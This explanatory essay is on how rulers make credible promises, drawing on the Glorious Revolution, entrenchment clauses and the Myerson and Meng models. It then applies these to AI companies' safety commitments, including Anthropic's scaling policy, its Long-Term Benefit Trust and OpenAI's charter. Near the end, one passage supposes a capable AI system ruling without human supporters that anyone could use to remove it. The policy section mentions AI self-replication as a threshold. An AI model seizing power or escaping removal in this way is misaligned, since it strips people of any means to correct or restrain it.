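Cox also disagrees with North and Weingast about which reforms mattered. They say Parliament gained a veto over default. Cox argues that no such veto is possible when the tax set aside for a loan brings in too little, because either side can then cause a default by refusing a new tax. In his account, Parliament gained control over whether the Crown could borrow and how long its income lasted.

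Earlier kings had received most of their revenue for life. Parliament granted William the customs duties for six months, then another six months, then one year, four years and five. Cox measures how much power this gave Parliament by calculating the present value of the income it could let lapse, as a share of the monarch's total:

T(1 + r)⁻ⁿ / (P + T),

where T is the temporary income, P the permanent income, n the number of years before Parliament can end T, and r the discount rate. William and Mary had about £2.2 million of temporary income and £0.7 million of permanent income. With one year to wait and a discount rate of 10 percent, the threat was worth 69 percent of their revenue. For James II the figure was 7 percent.

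The short grants constrained the king, which clause 61 had failed to do. He stood to lose future tax money, which Parliament already controlled, so nobody had to seize his castles to enforce the limit. If Parliament did nothing, the money stopped. Parliament also became more willing to grant taxes, since it no longer had to trust a king for life. Tax receipts, which had averaged £1.53 million a year from 1665 to 1685, more than doubled by 1695.

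Cutting off the king's funds, like the Iran snapback, was too blunt a penalty for everyday use, because doing it with an army in the field might lose the war. Parliament gradually developed a smaller penalty. By convention the king came to act only on the advice of ministers, and Parliament could threaten to withhold money until he dismissed a minister whose advice it disliked. Cox thinks this threat mattered more than the threat to remove the king, which North and Weingast emphasize more.

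North and Weingast's claim about the quantity of credit has held up better than the rest of their argument. Within a decade of the constitutional change, the Crown could borrow and tax far more. War alone doesn't explain this, since Parliament still authorised loans worth 46 percent of royal income in 1699–1700, after the war had ended. The change did not quickly make borrowing cheap, and elections still put creditors at risk. It may also have done little for ordinary property, since Cox finds that the Stuarts mostly attacked Parliament's rights. He expects gains mainly in assets that depended on royal permission. Average annual investment in roads and rivers, which needed such permission, more than doubled.

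### Can a lawmaker bind its later self?

The settlement of 1688 limited the king by making Parliament supreme, so Parliament then had the same difficulty making its promises credible. North and Weingast give several reasons why Parliament did not confiscate property, including independent courts and the interests of the Whigs. But it could legally have repealed any of the new limits.

In *The Concept of Law* (1961), the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart distinguished two possible meanings of "Parliament can make any law." Under the first, which he called continuing sovereignty, Parliament has unlimited power at every moment, so it can never bind a later Parliament. Under the second, which he called "self-embracing" sovereignty, Parliament can bind its successors by permanently giving up some of its own power. Hart compared the choice to an old question about whether an omnipotent God could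 destroy his own omnipotence.

Neither reading is logically required. Hart thought the right one depended on which rule a country's judges and officials actually accept, and that in Britain they accepted continuing sovereignty. Hobbes's claim that whoever can bind can also release therefore describes one possible legal system, and others can have a different rule.

A British case shows the effect of continuing sovereignty. The Fixed-term Parliaments Act of 2011 required two-thirds of all members of the House of Commons to vote for an early election, unless the government had lost a vote of confidence. In 2019 Boris Johnson's government failed three times to reach two-thirds. It then introduced a short bill that set an election date regardless of the 2011 Act. The bill passed by 438 votes to 20, but a majority of one would have been enough.

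The legislature of New South Wales in Australia had more success in binding its successors. In 1929 it passed a law requiring a referendum to abolish its upper house or to repeal the requirement itself. A new government later got both houses to pass bills that would do both, without holding a referendum. The courts stopped it from submitting the bills for royal assent, and in 1932 the Privy Council in London upheld their decision. The judges relied on a British statute of 1865 that required colonial legislatures to follow the procedures laid down in their own laws. The commitment held because it was enforceable under the law of a higher legislature, the British Parliament.

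A written constitution usually has no authority above it, so it relies on an amendment clause that makes change difficult. Whether lawmakers can use that clause to change the clause itself is disputed. The Danish jurist Alf Ross thought this led to a contradiction. Suppose a constitution can be amended only by a two-thirds vote, and lawmakers use such a vote to raise the requirement to three-quarters. The new rule is valid only because the old one authorised it, but it contradicts the old rule that two-thirds is enough. Ross argued that a valid inference cannot have a conclusion that contradicts one of its premises.

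In *On Self-Reference and a Puzzle in Constitutional Law* (1969), Ross proposed that there must be a deeper, unwritten rule under which people obey the authority set up by the amendment clause until that authority names a successor, and then obey the successor. On this view, nobody can legally amend the deeper rule. Hart had given a simpler answer to an earlier version of the puzzle. He argued that the old rule governs amendments until someone uses it to adopt a new one, and the new rule governs them afterwards, so the two never apply at the same time.

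Lawmakers do amend amendment clauses, and courts generally accept the results, which is a risk for anyone relying on a constitutional promise. If changing the promise takes a three-quarters vote but changing the amendment clause takes only two-thirds, a two-thirds majority can undo the promise by changing the clause first. The law in New South Wales avoided this weakness by also applying its requirement to its own repeal.

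### Clauses that nobody may amend

Some constitutions try to put certain promises beyond amendment. In 1933, after the government had arrested Germany's Communist deputies or driven them into hiding, the Reichstag used a two-thirds vote to let Hitler's cabinet make laws that departed from the constitution. Germany's Basic Law, adopted in 1949, can also be amended by a two-thirds vote in both chambers, but Article 79(3) rules out any amendment that affects the division of the country into states, the states' participation in lawmaking, or the principles in Articles 1 and 20. Those principles include human dignity, democracy and the rule that the state is bound by law.

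Article 79(3) of Germany's constitution does not list itself among the provisions it protects from amendment. Read literally, parliament could delete it with one two-thirds vote and abolish democracy with another. Most German constitutional lawyers reject this reading, because the article would be pointless if parliament could remove it first. India's Supreme Court used similar reasoning in 1980 to strike down an amendment in which Parliament had declared that its power to amend the constitution had no limit. The court held that Parliament could not use a limited power to make that same power unlimited.

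Both solutions depend on judges. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court has never struck down an amendment under Article 79(3), so nobody knows how a determined government would respond if it did. Such a government might try to take over the court first. Until December 2024, a simple majority in parliament could have changed the number of judges or the length of their terms. Germany then wrote both into the Basic Law, but a simple majority could still repeal the rule that judges be elected by two-thirds majorities, because that rule remains in ordinary legislation.

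Article 146 also provides that the Basic Law will lapse if the German people freely adopt a new constitution. Article 79(3) therefore protects a promise well against an ordinary parliament, but much less well against a revolution or a population that wants a new constitution.

### Ulysses and the constitution

In Homer's *Odyssey*, Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths. He orders his crew to tie him to the mast and to ignore him if he begs for release. Philosophers call it precommitment when people restrict their later choices because they expect to choose badly. Spinoza thought that kings do the same when they tell judges to disregard a royal order that breaks established law. *Ulysses Rebound* (Rothwell, 2025) collects several descriptions of constitutions as precommitments, including one by the economist Friedrich Hayek, who compared a constitution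 to Peter when sober binding Peter when drunk.

The philosopher Jon Elster did much to popularise the idea. In *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979), he suggested that periodic elections could be the electorate's way of "protecting itself against its own impulsiveness". In *Ulysses Unbound* (2000), he called this a mistake and added, "Obviously, no electorate ever did anything of the kind." He had come to think it misleading to treat a society as one large person. Rothwell recounts his two reasons: constitutions may bind people other than their makers, and may have no power to bind at all.

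The doubt about whether constitutions bind resembles Hobbes's objection. Ulysses could not untie himself, and his crew had wax in their ears, but a society has almost nobody outside itself to enforce its constitution. Judges are a weak substitute for outside enforcers because they can interpret the law in the government's favour, as Hobbes noted.

One reply is that a limit can be useful without being unbreakable. In *Ulysses and the Sirens*, Elster himself had described self-binding as a way to make a later decision more likely. In Denmark, parliament must pass a constitutional amendment, then pass it again after an election, before it goes to a referendum. If each parliament has a one in five chance of wanting to break a promise, independently of the one before, the chance that two in a row will want to break it is one in 25. In practice the same interests often persist, so the protection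 is weaker. A delay therefore protects much better against a passing panic than against a lasting shift in power.

Limits can also work by making a decision hard to reverse. Oren Perez, in Verfassungsblog's *Extra-Constitutional Commitment Mechanisms* (2022), compares a city that lowers its speed limit with one that builds speed bumps. A later mayor can repeal the limit with a vote but has to dig up the bumps. The United Kingdom's climate legislation makes reversal politically difficult instead. It created an independent committee to monitor the government. A later Parliament could abolish the committee or withhold its funding, but Perez expects that this would cause a damaging public row.

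The objection that constitutions bind others is partly about motives. Elster credited the Norwegian historian Jens Arup Seip with the remark that people in politics try to bind others, never themselves. Parliament's treatment of William III fits this description. But politicians who expect to lose power eventually may accept limits on themselves in order to limit their opponents. Mechanick explains many procedural limits on government in this way. The bargain depends on uncertainty about who will rule next, because a party confident of staying in power has much less reason to accept it.

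Constitutional limits also face an objection about legitimacy, since later generations never agreed to them. Thomas Jefferson argued in 1789 that the earth belongs to the living, and calculated from mortality tables that every constitution should expire after 19 years. Defenders of precommitment usually answer that the people did choose the limits in some indirect way. Rothwell rejects the assumption, shared by both sides, that a real commitment must be self-imposed. She argues that people often have no control over whether they are committed.

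The credibility of a ruler's promise depends little on who imposed the limits that enforce it. A lender to William III needed to know whether the king could escape Parliament's limits, not whether he had consented to them. Consent matters more for whether a successor will respect a limit, because a government that regards its predecessors' promises as illegitimate has an excuse to break them.

Perez suggests requiring unusually careful deliberation before lawmakers lock in a commitment, and building in a way to release it. An expiry date is one way to do this. The United States Constitution of 1787 barred Congress from banning the import of slaves before 1808, and barred any amendment of that rule until then. The southern states that had insisted on this protection kept it for the full twenty years, during which enslaved people who had no say in the agreement were brought to the country.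 Congress banned the trade from 1 January 1808, the first day it could.

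## Enforcement from inside: supporters who can remove a ruler

New South Wales could bind its later governments because the British Parliament stood above them and acted as an outside enforcer, a third party (such as a court or a stronger state) that can penalize a breach. Most rulers of independent countries have nobody above them. But they need soldiers to fight for them and officials to carry out their orders, and a ruler whom all of these people desert soon falls. These supporters can therefore act as inside enforcers, penalizing a breach by withdrawing their support.

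Supporters inside a regime can each be far weaker than the ruler and still enforce its promises, because they only have to stop helping, whereas an outside enforcer has to be strong enough to hurt the ruler. This partly answers Hobbes's argument that anyone able to hold a sovereign to its promises would be the real sovereign. No single general or minister needs that much power if the ruler can't do without them as a group. *Sovereignty as Exchange of Political Property Rights* accordingly defines a sovereign as someone who takes part in political bargains that no third party enforces.

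### A leader who needs captains

The economist Roger Myerson (2008), in *The Autocrat's Credibility Problem and Foundations of the Constitutional State*, models a leader who needs supporters to win power but can manage without them for long periods afterwards. The prize is an island that pays its ruler a steady income. The game runs as follows:

1. A leader who wants to rule promises each of his supporters, or "captains", an income for as long as he stays in power.
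2. The captains decide whether to fight for him, which costs each of them something.
3. The leader fights the current ruler. The more captains he has compared with his rival, the better his chances.
4. If he wins, he collects the island's income and decides whether to pay the captains.
5. After a random delay a new challenger arrives, and the captains decide again whether to fight.

Once a ruler has won, he is tempted to break his promises to his captains. Myerson assumes that islanders obey whoever won the last battle, because each expects the others to do so. The ruler therefore doesn't need his captains until the next challenger arrives, which may be years later.

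In Myerson's numerical example, the island yields 90 a year (taking his unit of time as a year). A challenger arrives every five years on average, fighting costs each captain 5, and everyone discounts future income at 5 percent a year. Each side has 30 captains and so an even chance of winning. A captain will then fight for a promised income of 2.5 a year. Once his leader has won, that income is worth 10 to him, allowing for the cost and risk of later battles, and an even chance of 10 just covers the cost of 5.

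The 30 captains cost the ruler 75 a year and leave him 15. Let R be the island's income, n the number of captains, Y each captain's pay, p the chance of winning a battle, λ the yearly rate of challenges and δ the discount rate. Keeping faith with the captains is worth

(R − nY) / (δ + λ − λp) = 15 / 0.15 = 100.

If the ruler pays nobody, he keeps the whole 90 until the next challenger defeats him, an income worth R/(δ + λ) = 90/0.25 = 360. He would therefore cheat. The captains can work this out before the first battle, so they stay home and he never wins power.

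The result depends on what the captains learn about each other and what they can do about it.

| Arrangement | What happens if the ruler cheats a captain | Most he can get by cheating | Largest rival force against which he can recruit anyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute ruler | Only that captain deserts | 360 | 12 |
| Weak court | All the captains refuse to fight the next challenger | 360 | 16 |
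| Strong court | The captains bring him down at once | 0 | 38 |

A "court" here is any place where supporters meet regularly and hear how the ruler has treated each of them. Against a rival with 30 captains, only a leader with a strong court can recruit. He keeps his promises because honesty is worth 100 to him and cheating nothing. Before the battle, when he has an even chance of winning, the arrangement is worth 50 to him. Without it he would have no captains and no chance of winning, so he gains by giving his supporters the means to overthrow him.

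Myerson's formulas also show why delayed punishment does so little to make a ruler's promises credible. A ruler with a weak court can credibly promise his captains at most a share pλ/(δ + λ) of his income. In the example, that limit is 40 percent, but the 30 captains need 83 percent. If a challenger came only once in fifty years, the limit would drop to about 14 percent. A ruler who is safer from challengers can therefore credibly promise his supporters less, unless they can remove him themselves.

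### How a court can fail

The victim of a broken promise secured by a bond may invent a breach to collect the money. A strong court avoids this problem because a captain who makes a false accusation brings down the ruler who pays him and loses a position worth 10. A captain whom the ruler has cheated has nothing left to lose by complaining. He may not have to speak, since the others will notice that he has stopped coming to court.

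But captains who can remove a ruler for cheating can also threaten to remove him unless he pays them more. Myerson considers the extreme case, in which the captains share everything equally and the leader becomes just another member. Each new recruit then takes a full share, so the group prefers to stay small. In the example, competing groups settle at 18 captains each instead of 30, and a single leader with a strong court could outnumber any such group.

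The ruler can also undo the arrangement by stopping his supporters from trusting one another. Myerson concedes that Ivan the Terrible and Stalin abused their courtiers in this way, but he treats them as exceptions whose early supporters misjudged them. Such exceptions are serious for anyone relying on a court, because Stalin killed many of the people who had helped him rise. The model explains why leaders accept a court when they are recruiting supporters, but it gives less reason to expect the court to last.

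Captains also have to control whom the ruler recruits. If he can freely replace them, he has no reason to pay them for past service. Byzantine emperors hired Scandinavian bodyguards partly because the newcomers had no ties to local factions. The emperors still had to pay these guards, but the guards had little reason to care how an emperor treated anyone else.

### Agreeing on what counts as a breach

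Unlike a few dozen courtiers, the people of a whole country can't meet in one hall. Weingast (1997), in *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law*, treats defending citizens' rights as a coordination problem, which is hard to solve because the ruler's actions affect different citizens differently.

An example shows the difficulty. Suppose farmers and merchants each have 8, and the ruler can take 6 from one group. Resisting costs each group 1 and succeeds only if both resist. If the ruler tries to rob the farmers and both groups resist, the farmers end up with 7 instead of 2. The merchants also end up with 7, but they would have kept 8 by not resisting.

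The merchants may still help the farmers if they expect to be robbed themselves one day. Suppose the ruler picks a victim at random each round, and a single failure to help ends all cooperation. By resisting, the merchants give up 1 now and save an average of 3 in each later round, so they should resist if the chance of another round is at least 25 percent. But the ruler can offer them half of what he takes from the farmers. Resisting would then cost them 4 and save only 1.5 a round, so they should resist only if the chance of another round is at least about 73 percent.

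Groups that want to help each other must also agree on which acts to resist. If the merchants think an emergency tax on farmers is legal, they will not help resist it, and farmers who expect this will probably pay. A written constitution can settle in advance which acts are illegal. For example, a rule that no tax is legal without a vote of the assembly gives both groups the same test, whereas they could disagree about whether a tax is "fair". Weingast argues that a limit on officials lasts only if respecting it is in their own interest. In this example, the ruler respects the limit because he expects both groups to resist if he breaks it.

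Hadfield and Weingast develop this idea into an account of law without a central enforcer. Ordinary people can punish a wrongdoer by refusing to cooperate with him, but they need an institution that tells them all which acts deserve punishment. In their model, this works only if the rules have qualities such as clarity, openness and stability.

Dragu and Polborn (2013) apply similar reasoning to the administrators who carry out a ruler's orders. An official ordered to jail the government's critics may be willing to refuse, but only if he expects his colleagues to refuse too. He has more reason to expect this when everyone knows what human rights law forbids and knows that everyone else knows it. They suggest that publicising such laws can therefore restrain a government even if no court enforces them.

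In laboratory versions of the two-group game, letting the groups communicate can help them resist together and deter the leader, even where communication should have no effect if players are purely self-interested. A real ruler, unlike the leader in these experiments, can censor the messages.

### Who guards the guardians

The Roman poet Juvenal asked who would guard the guards, meaning that a husband who has his wife watched can't trust the watchmen either. Leonid Hurwicz's Nobel lecture, *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?* (2007), contrasts Juvenal's question with Plato's view that it would be absurd for a city's guardians to need oversight. Hurwicz helped to found mechanism design, the study of rules that lead self-interested people to a desired result. He warned that even the most attractive set of rules remains a utopia if enforcing it is impossible or too expensive.

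In Myerson's court, the ruler and the captains guard each other, which avoids an endless chain of guards who each need another guard to watch them. The captains hold the ruler to his promises because their incomes depend on him, and he pays them because he needs their support to keep his position. None of them has to be unusually honest. But the arrangement works only while its members expect it to. If each captain expects the others to do nothing, he will do nothing too, and the ruler can safely ignore them.

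The guards may also take bribes or give in to threats. Bandeira (2024), in *Constitutions as Credible Constraints on Despots*, models a ruler who promises a low tax, waits until people have invested, and then asks a legislature to approve a higher one. He can bribe enough legislators to pass it, or ignore their vote and use force against those who opposed him. Bandeira finds that the threat of punishment by citizens afterwards isn't enough to make him keep his promise. Some legislators must also gain from opposing him at the time, and in the model they do, because one of them may replace him.

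The voting rule determines how many people the ruler has to bribe or crush. In a legislature of nine that decides by majority, he needs five votes to pass the tax, and five opponents can block it. If the rule requires unanimity, he has to bribe all nine, but a single opponent can block the tax, so he may need to crush only that one. If one vote is enough to pass it, he has to bribe only one legislator. Bandeira argues that this helps explain why majority rules are so common. He also favours open voting, since citizens can spare the legislators who opposed the ruler only if they know how each one voted.

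Bandeira's example of failure is Sudan. In 2019 the army overthrew the dictator Omar al-Bashir and agreed to share power with civilian leaders under a constitutional charter. The charter gave civilians government offices but let the army keep its weapons, and two years later General Abdel Fattah al-Burhan took full control in another coup.

### Institutions that give others real power

Anne Meng's *Accessing the state* (2019) argues that most institutions in dictatorships do not constrain anyone. Between 1946 and 2008, autocrats had a ruling party 87 percent of the time, a legislature 85 percent of the time and a constitution 93 percent of the time. Yet 44 percent of leadership changes in those years were not peaceful, and about half of the 471 coup attempts between 1950 and 2014 succeeded. Sixty-one percent of the ruling parties in power between 1946 and 2010 did not outlast their founding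 leader's death or departure.

In *Constraining Dictatorship*, Meng argues that an institution binds a ruler only if it gives particular people enough power to challenge him. A defence minister commands soldiers and money, and discontented politicians can easily rally around a vice president whom the constitution names as successor. A ruler who creates such posts therefore gives others the means to act against him.

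Her model has two periods, with a prize of 1 to divide in each. The leader offers the other members of the elite a share, and they can accept it or try to overthrow her. The following example is based on a draft of the article. Suppose a rebellion now would succeed with probability 0.85, and fighting would destroy a tenth of whatever the winner gets. Rebelling is worth 2 × 0.9 × 0.85 = 1.53 to the elite. The leader can offer them the whole prize in this period, which is 1. But they expect her to be stronger in the next period, when their probability of overthrowing her will be 0.45 on average and she will need to offer them only about 0.41. Accepting is therefore worth about 1.41 in total, less than the 1.53 from rebelling, so they rebel.

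She can't solve this by promising them more next year, because she would have no reason to keep the promise. But she can appoint them to posts that raise their average chance of overthrowing her next year to 59 percent. She will then have to offer them about 0.53, which brings the total to 1.53, and they accept. She expects to keep 0.47, compared with 0.27 if they rebel. In the draft, Meng shows that a leader facing this problem always prefers to share power, because she keeps what fighting would have destroyed.

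If a rebellion had less than about a 78 percent chance of success, this leader could buy off the elite with money alone and would share no power. Meng therefore predicts that leaders bind themselves when they start out weak. This is consistent with Myerson's model, in which successful leaders need strong courts, because the leader there accepts a court before he has won, when he depends on his captains. In both models a leader accepts limits because he needs other people's help, so the models give little reason to hope that a party will bind itself after it has become dominant.

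Meng tested her argument with data on 46 countries in sub-Saharan Africa from 1960 to 2010. She recorded whether constitutions had rules on succession and term limits, and whether leaders filled posts such as vice president and defence minister and kept the same people in them. She found that weak leaders who shared power in these ways faced fewer coup attempts and stayed in office longer than weak leaders who did not. This comparison is fairer than one between weak and strong leaders, but leaders chose whether to share power, and some may have done so because their rivals were already willing to cooperate.

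Two founding presidents illustrate the pattern. Ahmadou Ahidjo of Cameroon was unpopular in 1960 because many people saw him as France's candidate. He gave important ministries to politicians from other regions, and his own ethnic group often had less than its share. Félix Houphouët-Boigny of Côte d'Ivoire was a famous independence leader with few serious rivals. He left the vice presidency vacant and stayed in power until 1993. An unconstrained ruler can therefore last a long time, although his regime may not outlive him.

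President Sékou Touré, who founded Guinea's regime, had a party, a legislature and regular elections, but the constitution set out no clear succession. Days after he died in 1984, the army seized power and abolished the party, the legislature and elections. Tanzania's constitution names the vice president as successor, and when President John Magufuli died in 2021, Vice President Samia Suluhu Hassan took over. In *Winning the Game of Thrones*, Meng finds that African autocracies with this rule are more likely to have peaceful transitions. Naming a successor who has no power base does not work, because other factions have little reason to respect the choice.

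Cameroon also shows how such limits can end. In 1975 Ahidjo made Paul Biya prime minister and constitutional successor, and in 1982 he handed him the presidency. Ahidjo then lost a power struggle with Biya and went into exile, so the post had given Biya real power. Amsterdam (2021), introducing an interview with Meng, says Biya later tried to undo many of the constraints. In 2008 Cameroon abolished the presidential term limits it had adopted in 1996. By then Biya was much stronger than Ahidjo had been in 1960 and had less need to share power.

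### Rulers whom nobody dares to correct

A ruler who removes every possible challenger also loses people who could have warned of mistakes. *Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?* (Egorov and Sonin, 2026) explains how a rational dictator can end up in this position. In its model, a dictator relies on an adviser to tell her whether she is in danger. If she is, she can protect herself with a safe but expensive policy. The adviser may lie and say she is safe, hoping that the opposition will reward him after she falls.

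Competent advisers are more dangerous to a dictator in this model because they can be more confident that a betrayal will succeed. Suppose the dictator has an even chance of being in danger, and an adviser gets 1 for loyalty but loses 9 if he lies to her and she survives. An adviser whose information is right 90 percent of the time will betray her for any reward above about 2.1. One whose information is right only 60 percent of the time needs a reward above about 7.7, because he is more likely to misjudge the danger and lie to a dictator who survives.

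Repression makes this trade-off worse. A dictator who kills or imprisons her opponents faces fewer challenges for a while, but can expect the same treatment if she loses power. Because she has more to lose, she values loyalty more and appoints less competent people. They are more likely to misinform her by accident, so she makes worse decisions. The process continues even though it damages her rule, because each step is rational for her.

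Egorov and Sonin apply this to Vladimir Putin, who appointed as many as seven former bodyguards to senior government posts and, before invading Ukraine, ignored military and foreign policy experts unless they supported the invasion. Their evidence is a model and a set of historical examples, so it can't show how often repression has this effect. Democracies also make such mistakes, and Egorov and Sonin mention the American invasion of Iraq in 2003. The mechanism matters for promises as well as wars, because a ruler surrounded by frightened subordinates may not learn that an agency has broken a commitment, or how damaging the breach will be.

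In the same model, the dictator can partly solve this problem by consulting two advisers who get their information separately and playing safe if either reports danger. A traitor can then mislead her only if the other adviser lies too, so she can appoint more competent people. Higher stakes still push her towards less competent ones.

### People outside the court

Inside enforcement protects people whose treatment matters to the ruler's supporters. Myerson points out that if courtiers regard someone as alien, the ruler can cheat that person without losing the courtiers' trust. A captain has little reason to risk his income over a broken treaty with a small neighbour, particularly if he gets a share of the plunder. Supporters who want the plunder may turn against a ruler for keeping the treaty.

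Outsiders can gain some protection if influential insiders share their interests, as the Crown's creditors did after 1688. They may also benefit if a ruler's supporters see a broken promise to outsiders as a sign that the ruler could break promises to them too. Myerson suggests that a leader who proclaimed obedience to a constitution while gathering supporters will alarm them by violating it. A public promise that supporters have long treated as part of their own bargain with the ruler is therefore safer than a private assurance to a foreigner.

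Lenders seem to benefit indirectly. Sharman (2024) studied sub-Saharan Africa from 1990 to 2016 and found that autocracies with succession rules were more likely to issue sovereign bonds. He argues that the rules make coups less likely and can signal that the ruler is secure. This is evidence that inside constraints can give a government access to outside money, but a stable government can still default.

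The protected group has often grown when rulers needed more people. Myerson notes that military competition, from ancient Greece to modern Europe, pushed states to extend political rights because they needed the loyalty of larger armies. The same reasoning suggests that the group could shrink if rulers needed fewer people. Suppose a new weapon lets three technicians do the work of the 30 captains. The ruler could pay each technician ten times a captain's income for the same total, and would have no further reason to keep promises to the captains.

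A sufficiently capable AI system might be able to rule without human supporters. Such a ruler would have no court that could remove it and no motive to create one, since Myerson's leader accepts the risk of removal only because nobody will fight for him otherwise. Everyone else would then depend on outside enforcers, if any were strong enough, or on assets and cooperation that the ruler still wanted and could not seize.

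Supporters who expect to become unnecessary therefore have to bargain early, while the ruler still needs them to win. The captains can demand almost anything before the battle but very little once he can replace them. A promise of future income would be worthless by then, so they could instead insist on holding something he can't easily take back, or on a veto over the weapons that would replace them.

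## Limits that AI companies have placed on themselves

Myerson's leader accepts limits while he still needs captains to win. The companies that build the most capable AI systems are in a similar position, since they still need skilled researchers, investors and governments willing to let them operate. The best-documented promises of restraint come from OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and was founded in 2021 by former OpenAI staff. Members of the public are the weaker side. They would bear much of the harm from a disaster caused by a powerful model, but they can't see inside the companies and can do little on their own to punish a broken promise.

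### Promises to pause at a threshold

In a safety framework, a company states in advance what it will do if its models become dangerous. It names a worrying ability, such as helping someone with a basic science degree to make a biological weapon, and tests its models for it. If a model has the ability, the company must pause unless it has certain safeguards in place, such as filters against misuse and protection against theft.

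Anthropic (2023) introduced its Responsible Scaling Policy that September as a "public commitment" that would "evolve over time". The policy grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels, which became stricter as models became more capable. *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement welcoming the British government's interest in such policies, suggested that the commitment to pause was the most notable feature of Anthropic's own policy. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the last version before the change, still described "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" unless it had measures to keep the risk acceptable.

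Anthropic deposited nothing to back this promise, so it risked mainly its reputation. Reputation can matter a lot to a company that competes for scarce researchers. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that many of its recruits joined because of some responsible practice. The promise also seems to have affected the company's actions. In May 2025 it applied its third level of safeguards to a new model, Claude Opus 4, before establishing that the model needed them.

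The trigger was weaker, because Anthropic ran the tests, judged the results and could change the thresholds. In October 2024 it stopped treating a model's ability to copy itself and survive without human help as an automatic reason for stricter safeguards, which it said the ability did not justify. Reaching that threshold would now lead only to more tests. Anthropic also lengthened the usual interval between full evaluations from three months to six, and said that frequent testing had been crowding out better testing. Even if those reasons were good, Anthropic could formally keep its promise to pause while changing what would trigger a pause.

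### What Anthropic changed in February 2026

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* took effect on 24 February 2026. Anthropic now separates what it plans to do itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The strictest safeguards are in the industry list, and Anthropic writes, "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Its own safety goals are public targets that it will grade itself against, "not hard commitments".

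Anthropic argues that the danger to society depends on what every developer does. It says that if it stopped while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and it would lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. An executive told *TIME* that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Semafor also quotes a board member who preferred responding flexibly over tying the company "to the mast". Anthropic was not bound as firmly as Ulysses, whose crew would ignore his pleas, because its board could always release the company from its commitments.

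The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outside observers concluded Anthropic had broken its commitments. Some dismissed every AI company's safety commitments as worthless, asking why anyone else would make such a promise if Anthropic couldn't keep one.

The company can reply that it had always said the policy would change, and that it announced the change openly instead of quietly ignoring a threshold. But it conceded that the situation it feared, in which it paused while reckless rivals moved ahead, "has not yet arisen". It gave up the promise when keeping it only looked likely to put the company at a disadvantage. A promise to pause is most useful when pausing would do that, so the critics are right that this one provided little assurance.

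Anthropic retained some commitments to delay its models, but these commitments now depend on its competitors. They apply to "highly capable" models, which Anthropic defines as models that can compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one year.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has such a model, or soon will, and clear evidence that no competitor is close | To delay as needed until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
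| It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety case | To delay as needed until its own protections are at least as good |
| The race is close and at least one competitor is careless | No commitment to delay |

The outcome in the last row may be the most likely. Amodei has said that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Even if each of four competitors independently had an 80 percent chance of meeting the safety standard, the chance that all four would meet it is only 41 percent.

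Anthropic also decides whether a model is "highly capable", and a disagreement about this arose within months. In November 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, examined Anthropic's internal data and found that the company's AI development was moving about twice as fast as a year earlier. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that METR's Ajeya Cotra thought Anthropic had already crossed its threshold for dramatic acceleration. But METR's estimate ranged from about 1.3 to 3 times the earlier pace, and its baseline was 2024–25, whereas Anthropic's February definition used 2018–2024. An honest company could therefore argue either that it had crossed the threshold or that it had not. *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (ETV Bharat, 2026) reports that Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish said the company would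 publish its own assessment.

Under Anthropic's February policy, crossing the threshold would require an outside review of the company's risk report if the published version left out information that a safety researcher would need. Crossing it would not by itself stop development, and the reviewers could publish their criticisms but could not block a model. By the end of May, Anthropic had revised the policy three more times, according to its own list of versions.

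### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

A company can also restrain itself by giving other people power over its board. Anthropic announced its Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023. The trustees have no financial stake in the company, but they hold a special class of shares that lets them elect and remove some of its directors. The design gave them a growing share of the board seats, eventually a majority. They can replace a director without proving that the company broke a particular promise, which avoids the problem of defining a trigger.

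This is the kind of real power Meng looks for in dictatorships, because directors can dismiss a chief executive. The trustees have less direct control over safety policy. The chief executive and the company's Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to it, and the board approves them after consulting the Trust, so the board could drop the pledge to pause without the trustees' consent.

The February policy gives the Trust a veto in one case. If Anthropic justifies going ahead largely on the grounds that rivals' models pose similar dangers anyway, both the board and the Trust must approve the risk report. A company in a race would find this justification the most tempting. But changing the policy requires only the board's approval.

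A sufficiently large supermajority of stockholders can also change the Trust and its powers without the trustees' agreement, under "failsafe" provisions described in Anthropic's 2023 announcement. The required supermajority rises as the Trust gains power. Anthropic defended the provisions as a way to repair an untested arrangement, and a body that nobody could correct would carry its own risks. But investors are the people most likely to lose money if the trustees slow the company down. The Trust can therefore protect the public better against a greedy manager or divided investors than against nearly unanimous ones.

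### OpenAI's charter and its nonprofit

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" another project that came close to building artificial general intelligence first, if that project shared its values and took safety seriously. The charter defined artificial general intelligence as systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. It suggested a typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years.

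A promise to help the winner would directly address Anthropic's worry about rivals, because a company that expects help has less reason to cut corners. But OpenAI decides whether a rival is close enough and careful enough to qualify, and it loses nothing specific if it refuses. By November 2026, OpenAI's leaders were writing in *People must remain in control of the future* that AI developers "must continue to compete commercially and nationally" while agreeing on common safety standards.

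OpenAI's control by a nonprofit was a stronger constraint. The company began as a nonprofit in 2015 and in 2019 created a for-profit subsidiary that capped investors' returns. The nonprofit's board controlled the subsidiary and owed its duty to the mission of benefiting humanity, not to investors.

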